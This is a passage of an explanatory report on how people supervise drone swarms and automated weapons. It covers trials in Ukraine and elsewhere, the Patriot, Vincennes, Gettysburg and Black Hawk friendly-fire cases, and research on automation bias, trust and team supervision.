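"A single human" means one person giving orders to the swarm. Other people ran the dispatcher, changed batteries, revived drones and watched for danger, and a colleague told the commander which tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work into five roles. That team's commander set objectives and changed the plan but didn't command the swarm directly.

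Both commanders were also experts on their own system. They knew, for example, how the route planner was likely to misinterpret an order. A soldier with a few weeks of training might need longer to diagnose the same fault. Two people are also too few to show how much supervisors differ.

The printed codes spared the commander one of the hardest parts of a real mission, which is judging unclear pictures. Once a camera read a code, the system could look up whether it represented a civilian or a fighter. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the links unreliable. Adams and colleagues accept that a system with more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload.

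The increase in the supervisor's workload could be large. Suppose 100 robots each identify 20 objects and get 1% of them wrong. That makes 20 errors among 2,000 identifications. If the software can't flag the doubtful ones, the supervisor has to check all 2,000 to be sure of finding the errors. At 15 seconds each, this takes more than eight hours.

The interface was also designed for a fast, reliable link between the commander and the swarm, but the link was often slow or unreliable during the exercise. At one point, the positions on the display were half a minute or more out of date, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said. At other times, the team restarted the network and every robot, which an enemy jamming the link would be unlikely to allow.

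Adams and colleagues say the commanders completed their missions, but the study measured workload and did not count missed targets or wrong actions. Nobody planted a false identification to see whether the commander would notice. A commander could therefore finish a mission with a normal workload score but still have missed a serious mistake, perhaps because they skipped the work of checking for mistakes.

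The exercise supports the narrower conclusion that an expert with helpers and a prepared plan could launch and redirect about 90 real robots in shifts of up to about three hours, with only brief periods of estimated overload. That is far more robots than the laboratory studies would suggest, largely because the robots planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries flew home and handed over their tasks automatically. Adams said in the interview, "I'm not saying it's a final solution."

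### Groups of drones in the war in Ukraine

Since then, armed forces have begun to use supervised groups in combat, but reports come mostly from the forces themselves and their suppliers. The term "swarm" can also mislead. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) points out that people routinely apply it to Russia's large attacks with Shahed drones. The size of an attack doesn't show that the drones coordinate with each other or that one person supervises them.

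The clearest official account, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), describes cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each drone by hand only in the final minutes.

The ministry doesn't say how large the groups were. It reports that deliveries doubled within a month in the Da Vinci Wolves, one of the first battalions to use the system regularly. It doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion made before, or whether the battalion also received more drones or operators, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the new way of control.

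Flying the last few minutes by hand also limits how many deliveries one operator can make. If each takes three minutes, the operator can complete at most 20 an hour, however many drones are in the air. The drones also have to arrive at least three minutes apart, or some will have to circle within reach of the enemy. Staggering takeoffs helps, but a headwind or a detour can still make two drones arrive together.

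*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns five bombers to one operator because it is short of people. Five is within the range that several fan-out studies found for demanding missions, but a unit may accept a heavy workload or more lost drones if the alternative is leaving some aircraft on the ground.

Other drones may attack without anyone supervising the final choice. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that a small Russian drone flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 but hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and other drones and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The claim is Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon, and the incident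 involved a single drone rather than a supervised group.

### Trials with live weapons

In a test by US service members at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 13 January 2026, one operator commanded three attack drones that hit three separate targets at the same time, according to Prus in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. The account comes from Auterion, which supplied the software. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* links the trial to the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme. Breaking Defense described a Swarm Forge experiment, probably the same one, in which the operator only designated the targets.

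Sending three drones against three targets tests coordinated timing more than the supervisor's capacity, because with one target for each drone, the supervisor can make all the important decisions before the attack. The supervisor's job would be harder if a fourth target appeared while the drones were on their way, or if one of the three turned out to be a civilian vehicle.

A Swedish trial left more to the machine, but it involved only one drone. It took place in January and was reported in September 2026. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) describes how a small BAE Systems drone flew over a snow-covered range and detected several objects. Scaleout's software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it.

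People defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button to start it. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map drawn by a person. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not intervene. People decided where the drone could act and what it could look for, while the software chose the particular target.

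The test shows that a small aircraft can carry out these steps with its own computer. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because the standby pilot watched only one drone and never had to stop it. A pilot responsible for ten such drones would have to notice which one was about to make a mistake, perhaps while several were choosing targets at once. Scaleout also describes testing an onboard system on a different drone at Karlskoga, Sweden, at −18 °C, which may have been a separate flight.

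### What the manufacturers claim

The largest number comes from the Swedish company Saab, whose software lets one soldier control up to 100 reconnaissance drones at once, according to Heise's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*. SOFX's *Sweden to Test Advanced Drone Swarm Technology in March* (2025) reported that the Swedish army would try the system in the Arctic Strike exercise that spring. The figure of 100 is what the software is meant to handle, not a measured limit on how many drones a soldier can control. A high number is also easier to reach in reconnaissance because the soldier doesn't have to approve an attack for each drone.

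The Ukrainian software supplier Swarmer has the most claimed combat experience. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. In the arrangement they describe, the software determines which drone is best able to continue a mission, based on its location, payload and chance of survival. The operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

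Fink and Westlake help develop such systems, so they have an interest in presenting them well. They also don't say how many of the 100,000 missions involved more than one drone, or how many drones each operator supervised. The total therefore shows that the software is widely used, but not that one person regularly commands a large group.

In June 2026, the US company Shield AI announced a test in Oklahoma with two types of aircraft. One type circled high up as a radio relay while faster attack drones flew below. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports that people loaded a general plan before take-off, and the software then changed routes and reassigned targets in flight without human help. The account doesn't give the number of aircraft. Like DARPA's CODE flights, the test provides much less evidence about supervision than about coordination.

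The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics also says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. To compare such demonstrations, a buyer would need to know how many aircraft were active at once, how often each needed a decision, how many other people helped, and how many errors the operator missed.

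## Why do supervisors miss the machine's errors?

A supervisor with many vehicles may miss an error on one while watching another. But people also miss errors on tracks they are watching closely. In 2003, for example, Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after mistaking them for enemy missiles.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot's computers track and classify objects in the air. The control station shows the classifications as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is management by consent, and its automatic mode is management by exception. Cummings and colleagues attribute the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 to problems in the automatic mode, which gives operators about 15 seconds to veto. The evidence supports this explanation for at most some of the incidents.

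The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw an icon for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent the track an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. They got no answer and launched a missile, killing both men in the Tornado.

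The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot software classified the track as a missile based on its flight path and the missing IFF reply. When the Patriot crew checked for a reply, they were therefore repeating part of the software's test. The software's criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

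The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. In an MIT thesis on the accident, McCarthy notes that they had no second method of identifying the aircraft. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

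Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy missile system and fired on it. Nobody was hurt. The Patriot did not launch a missile, so its operators had no launch to veto.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. One battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, and another battery did the same seconds later. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

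In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who studied the shootings for the Army, gives a different account of the order. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion level said, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

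In Hawley's account, there was no ballistic missile. Interference between radars had created a false track, and the interceptor's own seeker found the jet while searching for a missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report may have had the same cause as the first and added little evidence.

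Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries. Unlike the public summary, his account explains how a crew could mistake a jet for something much faster. However, it was published 14 years after the shootdown, and the full inquiry reports are classified. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary gave no details of the violations.

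| Aircraft | Who or what fired | Time to decide | Was automatic mode the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 23 March | The Patriot crew | About one minute | Unclear, because the British inquiry doesn't state the mode |
| F-16, 25 March | The F-16's pilot | Patriot launched nothing | No |
| F/A-18, 2 April | The software, once the launchers were ready (Hawley), or operators following an order to launch (Central Command) | Not published | Largely, in Hawley's account |

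None of these accounts confirms the 15 seconds. The belief that the shoot-downs happened in automatic mode predates the US findings on the Tornado. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), dated the day before the US announced those findings, label that mode "Shoot-downs believed to be in this mode". The word "autonomous" may have added to the confusion. Cummings and colleagues take the Army's phrase "autonomous operations" to mean automatic mode, but in the British inquiry it means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) advised against both automatic mode and "autonomous fire units".

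Mistakes were likely in any operating mode because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But US batteries fired on only 11 targets, so 18% of the targets they engaged were friendly aircraft. A crew could watch thousands of flights without seeing a mistake and conclude that the icons were always right.

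*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information didn't reach the Army's operator training. The general who asked for the study described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### When the machine was right

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* reports that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

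The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. If the display read 10,400 feet, a controller could tell that the aircraft was climbing only by remembering, or having written down, that it had read 10,100 feet a few seconds earlier. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued in the 1970s for a rate-of-change indicator.

Researchers have proposed two more specific explanations. The crew may have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude, or they may have looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis had apparently replaced the airliner's track number, 4474, with one from another ship, and then given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. This hazard would be particular to networks, because the number changed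 as a result of two ships sharing tracks.

The official inquiries placed more weight on "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence that doesn't fit. Later studies gave more weight to information overload and awkward displays. The two explanations are compatible, because people are more likely to rely on their expectations when the display makes the facts hard to check.

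In December 2024, a missing signal again contributed to a shooting when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea and hit one. The jet's crew ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, and the people on watch didn't know their IFF system had failed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's inquiry, which blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and the data link were working.

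A missing reply can mean an enemy, a fault in the aircraft or a fault in the ship, and the display has to show which. The confusion continued even after someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", and the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it or they could have checked it. The crew's launch against the Tornado resembles a commission error, except that the crew had almost nothing to check the machine's advice against.

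The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested both errors for NASA in an experiment she describes in *Automation*. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target while also responding to gauges and points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. The table shows the average number that people handled correctly. The unaided group's figure for the six events with wrong advice is not in the study, but it follows from the totals.

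| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for people without it. (Skitka's discussion gives their accuracy on these events as 65%, but the averages work out to 59%.) They also followed about two-thirds of its wrong advice. They still did better overall because the aid was usually right.

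On these figures, the aid would improve overall performance only if it failed in fewer than roughly one event in five. When it was correct, it raised the success rate from 81.6% to 94.4%, about 13 points. When it failed, the success rate fell from 98.5% to 47%, about 52 points. This rough estimate assumes that every error matters equally and that people would treat a worse aid in the same way. The scoring was also more lenient for unannounced events, where any response counted.

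On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Still, those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A person can doubt a machine in general yet fail to check it at a particular moment.

Knowledge of AI may also matter. In an earlier survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results may not carry over to trained crews.

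Individual habits are only part of the cause. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* divides the influences into users, technical design and organisations. All three were present with Patriot: crews trusted the icons, the software's criteria were too broad, and the Army trained people to fire quickly.

### Disuse and the recovery of trust

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that works well, which researchers call disuse. In Skitka's experiment, someone who ignored the aid completely would have made about 11 fewer correct responses in the 88 events the aid handled properly. Olsen and Wood's users showed a milder form of disuse when they gave their robots easy goals.

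Trust in Patriot fell from too much to very little in less than two weeks. After the F/A-18 shooting, Hawley writes, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorisation, this effectively took Patriot out of use. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. No more missiles came after the restriction, but if one had, the restriction could have led to deaths.

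Trust usually falls faster than it recovers. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant and found that trust dropped after a fault and returned only gradually. In a simple invented model, trust runs from 0 to 1, a failure cuts it by 30%, and each success closes 5% of the remaining gap to 1. A supervisor's trust that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.63 after one failure and needs 26 successes to recover.

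A supervisor who stops using the machine doesn't see its successes, so trust may never recover. One solution is to record how often the machine's recommendations are right without acting on them. This is safe, but it takes time, and somebody has to establish the correct answers.

### False alarms, misses and the 70% threshold

A machine that warns of problems can fail by missing one or by raising a false alarm. If it often misses problems, people learn to watch the raw data themselves, which takes attention away from other work. If it often raises false alarms, they respond more slowly or stop responding. In experiments by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, false alarms did more harm overall, because they made people less willing to act on warnings and to rely on the machine when it was silent.

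Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review combined the results of 20 studies and found that people tended to do worse with a diagnostic aid than without one when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. My estimate of about 80% from Skitka's data is higher, but the tasks were different and my estimate assumes people's behaviour stays constant.

The 70% threshold is an average across experiments, and it can't show whether a weapon is safe enough because it counts a missed gauge and a destroyed aircraft as equal errors. By one measure, Patriot passed the threshold, since nine of its 11 engagements (82%) were against real missiles, but the other two killed three people.

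The type of error also matters when one person supervises many vehicles. If 20 aircraft each raise one false alarm an hour and each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, the supervisor spends ten minutes of every hour checking false alarms. A higher alarm threshold would reduce this time but cause more misses, which the supervisor may not discover until much later.

### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

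*Accountability.* In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites it in a thesis on accountability and automation as evidence that accountability can improve performance. In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable in a simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, perhaps because they were more careful people.

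Accountability works by making people check more often, and those checks take time. In the earlier queueing example, eight vehicles kept the supervisor busy 67% of the time with requests that took 10 seconds each. Five extra seconds of checking per request would raise this to 100%, and the queue would grow without limit. If the supervisor checked only one request in ten, such as those involving weapons, they would be busy 70% of the time.

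Holding operators accountable also doesn't give them information they lack. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had every reason to decide correctly because they believed a missile was heading for them, so threatening them with punishment might have made little difference.

In a 2006 flight-simulator study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continuous updates of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. The updates helped them notice when the aid was likely to be wrong.

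However, the display has to show the probability that a track is a missile, not how closely it matches the software's missile profile. Suppose software in the Iraq war had detected all nine missiles and mislabelled one flight in 5,000 as a missile. It would have produced about eight false missile icons, so only 53% of its missile icons would have been correct. A track could match the profile by 95% and still have little better than an even chance of being a missile. Showing the crew the 95% figure would probably encourage them to fire.

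The crew also needs to know how much confidence is enough. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is *k* times as bad as letting a missile through, firing makes sense only when the probability *p* of a real missile satisfies

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If hitting a friendly aircraft is as bad as failing to fire at a hostile one, the crew should fire when the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 50%, so 53% is just enough. If hitting a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 91%. The crew may need only a second or two to read the number, but if it leaves them uncertain, they have a reason to seek more evidence, which takes longer.

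*An independent check.* A second person is not enough by itself. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind, perhaps partly because the second student also had a page of multiplication problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation didn't help, nor did telling people in training that they must verify.

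A check helps most when it uses different evidence from the system it is checking. Suppose two radars each produce a false missile track in one case in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in one case in a million. If the same interference affects both, they could be wrong together in as many as one case in 1,000. The second radar would then make operators more confident without making the track more reliable. The wider air picture at battalion headquarters would have been a useful check in the Tornado case.

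Whether a crew has time for such a check depends on the threat. If the call through the neighbouring battery had taken 40 seconds, it would have fitted into the crew's minute but not into a 15-second veto window. A check is harder to fit in against a ballistic missile. The MIT slides give a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile, but the crew can't use the time the radar takes to detect and classify the missile or the time the interceptor needs.

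A guaranteed pause is a simpler alternative. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems, probably including Patriot, would be exempt. Five seconds is also far less than the minute available to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and that crew's main problem was having too little information to use in the time they had.

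Students in Skitka's study followed wrong advice less often when their training explained automation bias and how to avoid it. They still averaged 2.6 of these commission errors in six opportunities, compared with 3.8 after normal training. The training had no effect on omission errors. It may be easier to learn to question a recommendation than to notice that one is missing.

This kind of training takes time before a mission, and any extra checks take time during it. Failures also have to be more common in training than in real life. At the rate seen in Iraq, a crew could watch 20,000 flights before seeing one wrongful shootdown. If instructors put a misclassified aircraft into one drill in ten, a crew would see five in 50 drills. Crews may then expect failures too often and hesitate over a real missile, so they also need to learn which conditions make the software unreliable.

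After 2003, the Army added incidents like those in Iraq to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and that crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

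## How can a commander oversee several supervisors?

When a fleet of machines is too large for one person to supervise, armed forces can divide it between several supervisors and put a commander over them. Cummings and colleagues expect networks to take over much of the work of passing orders down, but someone will still have to monitor how well the supervisors perform.

### What the commander can see

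A drone supervisor typing and clicking at a screen looks much the same whether the work is going well or badly. The commander sees how the supervisor uses the software and later sees the results, which may occur far away. Poor results may be caused by failing automation rather than by the supervisor.

A commander may see a supervisor responding slowly either because more requests are arriving or because the supervisor is taking longer over each one. In the earlier queueing example, eight aircraft sent a total of four requests a minute, each request took 10 seconds to handle, and the average wait was 20 seconds. If a faulty sensor raises the number of requests by a quarter, the average wait grows to 50 seconds. If the supervisor is tired and takes a quarter longer over each request, it grows to just over a minute.

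Software could help by recording the number of requests and the handling time separately. More requests suggest a problem with the aircraft or a harder mission, while longer handling times suggest a problem with the supervisor or a confusing display. The commander can also compare supervisors, since a fault in shared software should slow them all down. Another option is to reassign a troublesome aircraft and see whether the trouble continues, but the new supervisor needs time to catch up.

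Cummings and colleagues consider giving the monitoring job to a computer. It could take in data from every screen at once, which a human commander cannot do. But it would follow fixed rules, and it couldn't detect from a conversation that someone was about to struggle.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

Each member of a team needs situation awareness for their own job. They also need shared situation awareness, which covers only the points where their jobs overlap. For example, a controller who directs fighters has to know about friendly helicopters in the same airspace.

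On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where a coalition was enforcing a no-fly zone. The sequence below comes from *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military inquiries by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress.

The Black Hawks were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives from Zakhu to Irbil while the F-15s searched the same area for hostile aircraft. An AWACS, a large radar aircraft with a team of controllers on board, was overseeing the airspace from Turkey. The AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had left Zakhu and were flying further into the zone, but the F-15 pilots didn't know they were there.

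The F-15 pilots detected two unknown aircraft, failed to identify them electronically and twice reported them to the AWACS. Nobody told the pilots about the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews couldn't hear the conversation because they were on another radio frequency. Each F-15 then made a single pass, probably too fast and too far away for its pilot to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman hadn't been able to identify them but didn't say so. Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people on the helicopters died.

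Leveson, Allen and Storey show in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that different people each had only part of the knowledge about the helicopters that GAO attributes to "the AWACS".

| Person | What they knew | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| En-route controller | The helicopters had left Zakhu for "Lima" | "Lima" meant Irbil, deep inside the zone |
| No-fly-zone controller | The F-15s had entered the zone | The helicopters were there too, because nobody had handed them over |
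| Senior director of the controllers | The helicopters' symbol had lost its radar signal | They were still flying |
| F-15 pilots | Two slow, low aircraft were ahead | Any friendly helicopters were in the area |
| Commander of the whole operation | F-16 pilots received helicopter schedules | F-15 pilots did not |

The display made it easier to forget the helicopters because the letter H that marked them disappeared when mountains blocked their signals. A surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the lost symbol, but the director didn't respond and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. The director later said the crew had dropped the symbol partly to avoid sending commanders on the ground an inaccurate position.

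Several people were supposed to catch such mistakes. The controllers were working together for the first time, so two experienced instructors flew with them. One was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap. The AWACS commander had flown only one mission in three months and wasn't qualified to fly that day, according to The Independent. An officer called the Airborne Command Element was also on board and had authority to stop the attack. The F-15 pilots were required to report unknown aircraft to this officer but didn't.

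The operation's commander had tried to check how things worked in practice. He often flew in the helicopters, where the AWACS seemed to be following them properly. He also flew F-16s and saw the helicopter schedules at the squadron's briefings. But the squadron had the schedules only because its leader had made a special effort to get them. A commander who watches one drone supervisor at work could make the same mistake by assuming that the others work the same way.

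Within a day of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily flying orders. The Black Hawks and F-15s all had crews on board, so the case shows how a network can fail to pass on information but not how people supervise autonomous vehicles.

### What a second supervisor adds

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested whether two people could do twice the work of one. Forty-eight people searched a simulated site for explosives, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Half the individuals and half the pairs had six robots that looked for bombs inside five buildings. The rest also had eight robots that cleared mines outdoors.

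With only the bomb robots, people working alone found an average of 5 bombs in 20 minutes, and pairs found 7.1, about 42% more. With both kinds of robot, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5, only about 9% more.

Whetten and colleagues attribute the bomb result to *task saturation*, the point at which using more robots no longer improves performance. The pairs used more robots than individuals did, but there were only five buildings to search. The researchers attribute the mine result to *task diffusion*, in which the remaining work becomes harder and less relevant as the task goes on. Most mines were near building entrances, and once those were gone, the rest were harder to find and mattered less.

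The second person did reduce the workload. In the task with mines, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone and reported 27% less time pressure. A military commander might value this spare attention more than a few extra mines, because supervisors could use it to check the machines' work.

Pairs also found more mines when one partner used many more of the mine robots than the other, with a correlation of 0.89. Whetten and colleagues take this as evidence for specialisation. But a pair that hardly used the mine robots would find few mines and also show little difference between partners, so part of the correlation may reflect how many of these robots the pair used. The correlation also comes from only eight pairs. Nine of the 16 pairs in the whole experiment were married couples, who may coordinate better than supervisors who have just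 met.

In a separate simulation, two operators with five robots each outperformed one fully occupied operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication between them. The two operators had time to help robots before the robots' performance fell too far. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how much early help improves performance, and using two operators doubles the staff required.

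### Specialists or generalists

A commander also has to decide how to divide a mixed fleet. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci (2009) gave ten teams of three people a simulated rescue mission with nine vehicles. Scout vehicles identified 16 unknown contacts, rescue vehicles dropped aid to friendly ones, and armed vehicles destroyed threats. Each person controlled all the vehicles of one type in specialist teams and one vehicle of each type in generalist teams. Contacts appeared either every 30 seconds or in two bursts.

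When contacts arrived steadily, specialist teams dealt with them faster than generalist teams did. Bursts slowed the specialists but not the generalists, who could share the extra work, and the difference between the teams was no longer significant. The specialists' overall advantage is uncertain. The paper reports a p-value below 0.01, but the accompanying test statistic (*F* = 1.484) corresponds to about 0.23, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

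Cummings and Mekdeci also built a queueing simulation with several operators. They first assumed that specialists had no need to communicate, and the model predicted times that were too short when contacts arrived steadily. The specialists had sent messages and watched each other's vehicles anyway. Once the model included this, its results matched all four conditions within the margin of error. They had built the model with data from the same ten teams, so the match doesn't show that it can predict a new team's performance.

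In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) reexamined the records to see why generalists were slower. Generalist teams sent two vehicles to the same contact about 17 times per session, compared with 10 for specialist teams. Other contacts got no vehicle. One operator sent vehicles to four contacts that teammates had already claimed. All three of that operator's vehicles ended up idle while another contact remained unassigned.

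Gao and colleagues then tested displays that showed which contacts were still unclaimed. Twenty-four new teams, all generalists, used each of four versions.

| Display | Average time to deal with a contact | Chat messages | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard map | 292 seconds | 13.8 | 49.8 |
| Claimed contacts turn white and shrink | 277 seconds | 5.8 | 47.8 |
| List of unclaimed contacts | 262 seconds | 5.2 | 47.5 |
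| Both | 242 seconds | 5.0 | 45.9 |

The two aids together reduced the average time by 17%. The white symbols reduced duplicated work, but the list alone hardly did. Participants found the list most useful for noticing new or forgotten contacts, although the time contacts waited for a vehicle didn't fall significantly. A similar list could show a commander which tasks nobody is doing.

Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simplified shared display improved team performance, but full copies of teammates' screens reduced performance and increased workload.

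### Four ways to step in

Cummings and colleagues list four things a commander can do when a supervisor is struggling: warn the person, redistribute the work, change the team or its automation, or change the mission.

A warning is quick and can help someone who has spent too long on one aircraft, but it is another interruption for someone who is already overloaded. People may also ignore it. About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, F-15 pilots at first disregarded an order from the Airborne Command Element to break off an intercept. GAO reports that the director of air operations then repeated the rule that fighter pilots must report to that officer. The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks still didn't report to the officer.

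Redistributing work helps only if another supervisor has time for it. Suppose three supervisors have 11, 6 and 6 aircraft, and each aircraft takes up about 8% of a person's time. The first supervisor is busy 92% of the time. Dividing the aircraft 8, 8 and 7 brings everyone below the 70% limit from the earlier studies. With 11, 9 and 9 aircraft, no division would bring all three below the limit. The supervisor who receives the aircraft also needs the right skills, and deciding how to reassign them adds to the commander's own workload. In a networked fleet, the commander may have to reassign several aircraft together because they depend on each other.

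The commander can bring in another person or let the software do more. A newcomer needs equipment, training and time to understand the situation. Cummings and colleagues describe a case from 1998, when an Australian air traffic controller and a supervisor noticed that two Boeing 737s would come too close in 90 minutes and marked the conflict for later action. Traffic increased and a third controller came to help, but all three overlooked the conflict until one of the aircraft alerted them at the last minute.

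Raising the level of automation works faster, but it is dangerous if the commander has misjudged the cause of the problem. If the supervisor is slow because they are correcting bad routes from the software, more automation removes those corrections. If the supervisor has too little to do, the commander may need to lower the level instead.

Changing the mission means extending the deadline or accepting a smaller result. This may do little harm when the remaining work has become less relevant, as with the last mines in Whetten and colleagues' experiment. But it may be impossible if other forces depend on the result, for example if troops are about to enter the area the drones are searching.

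### When everyone expects someone else to act

People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with others, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people can treat the computer as another member of the group, and so leave the task to it as well as to each other.

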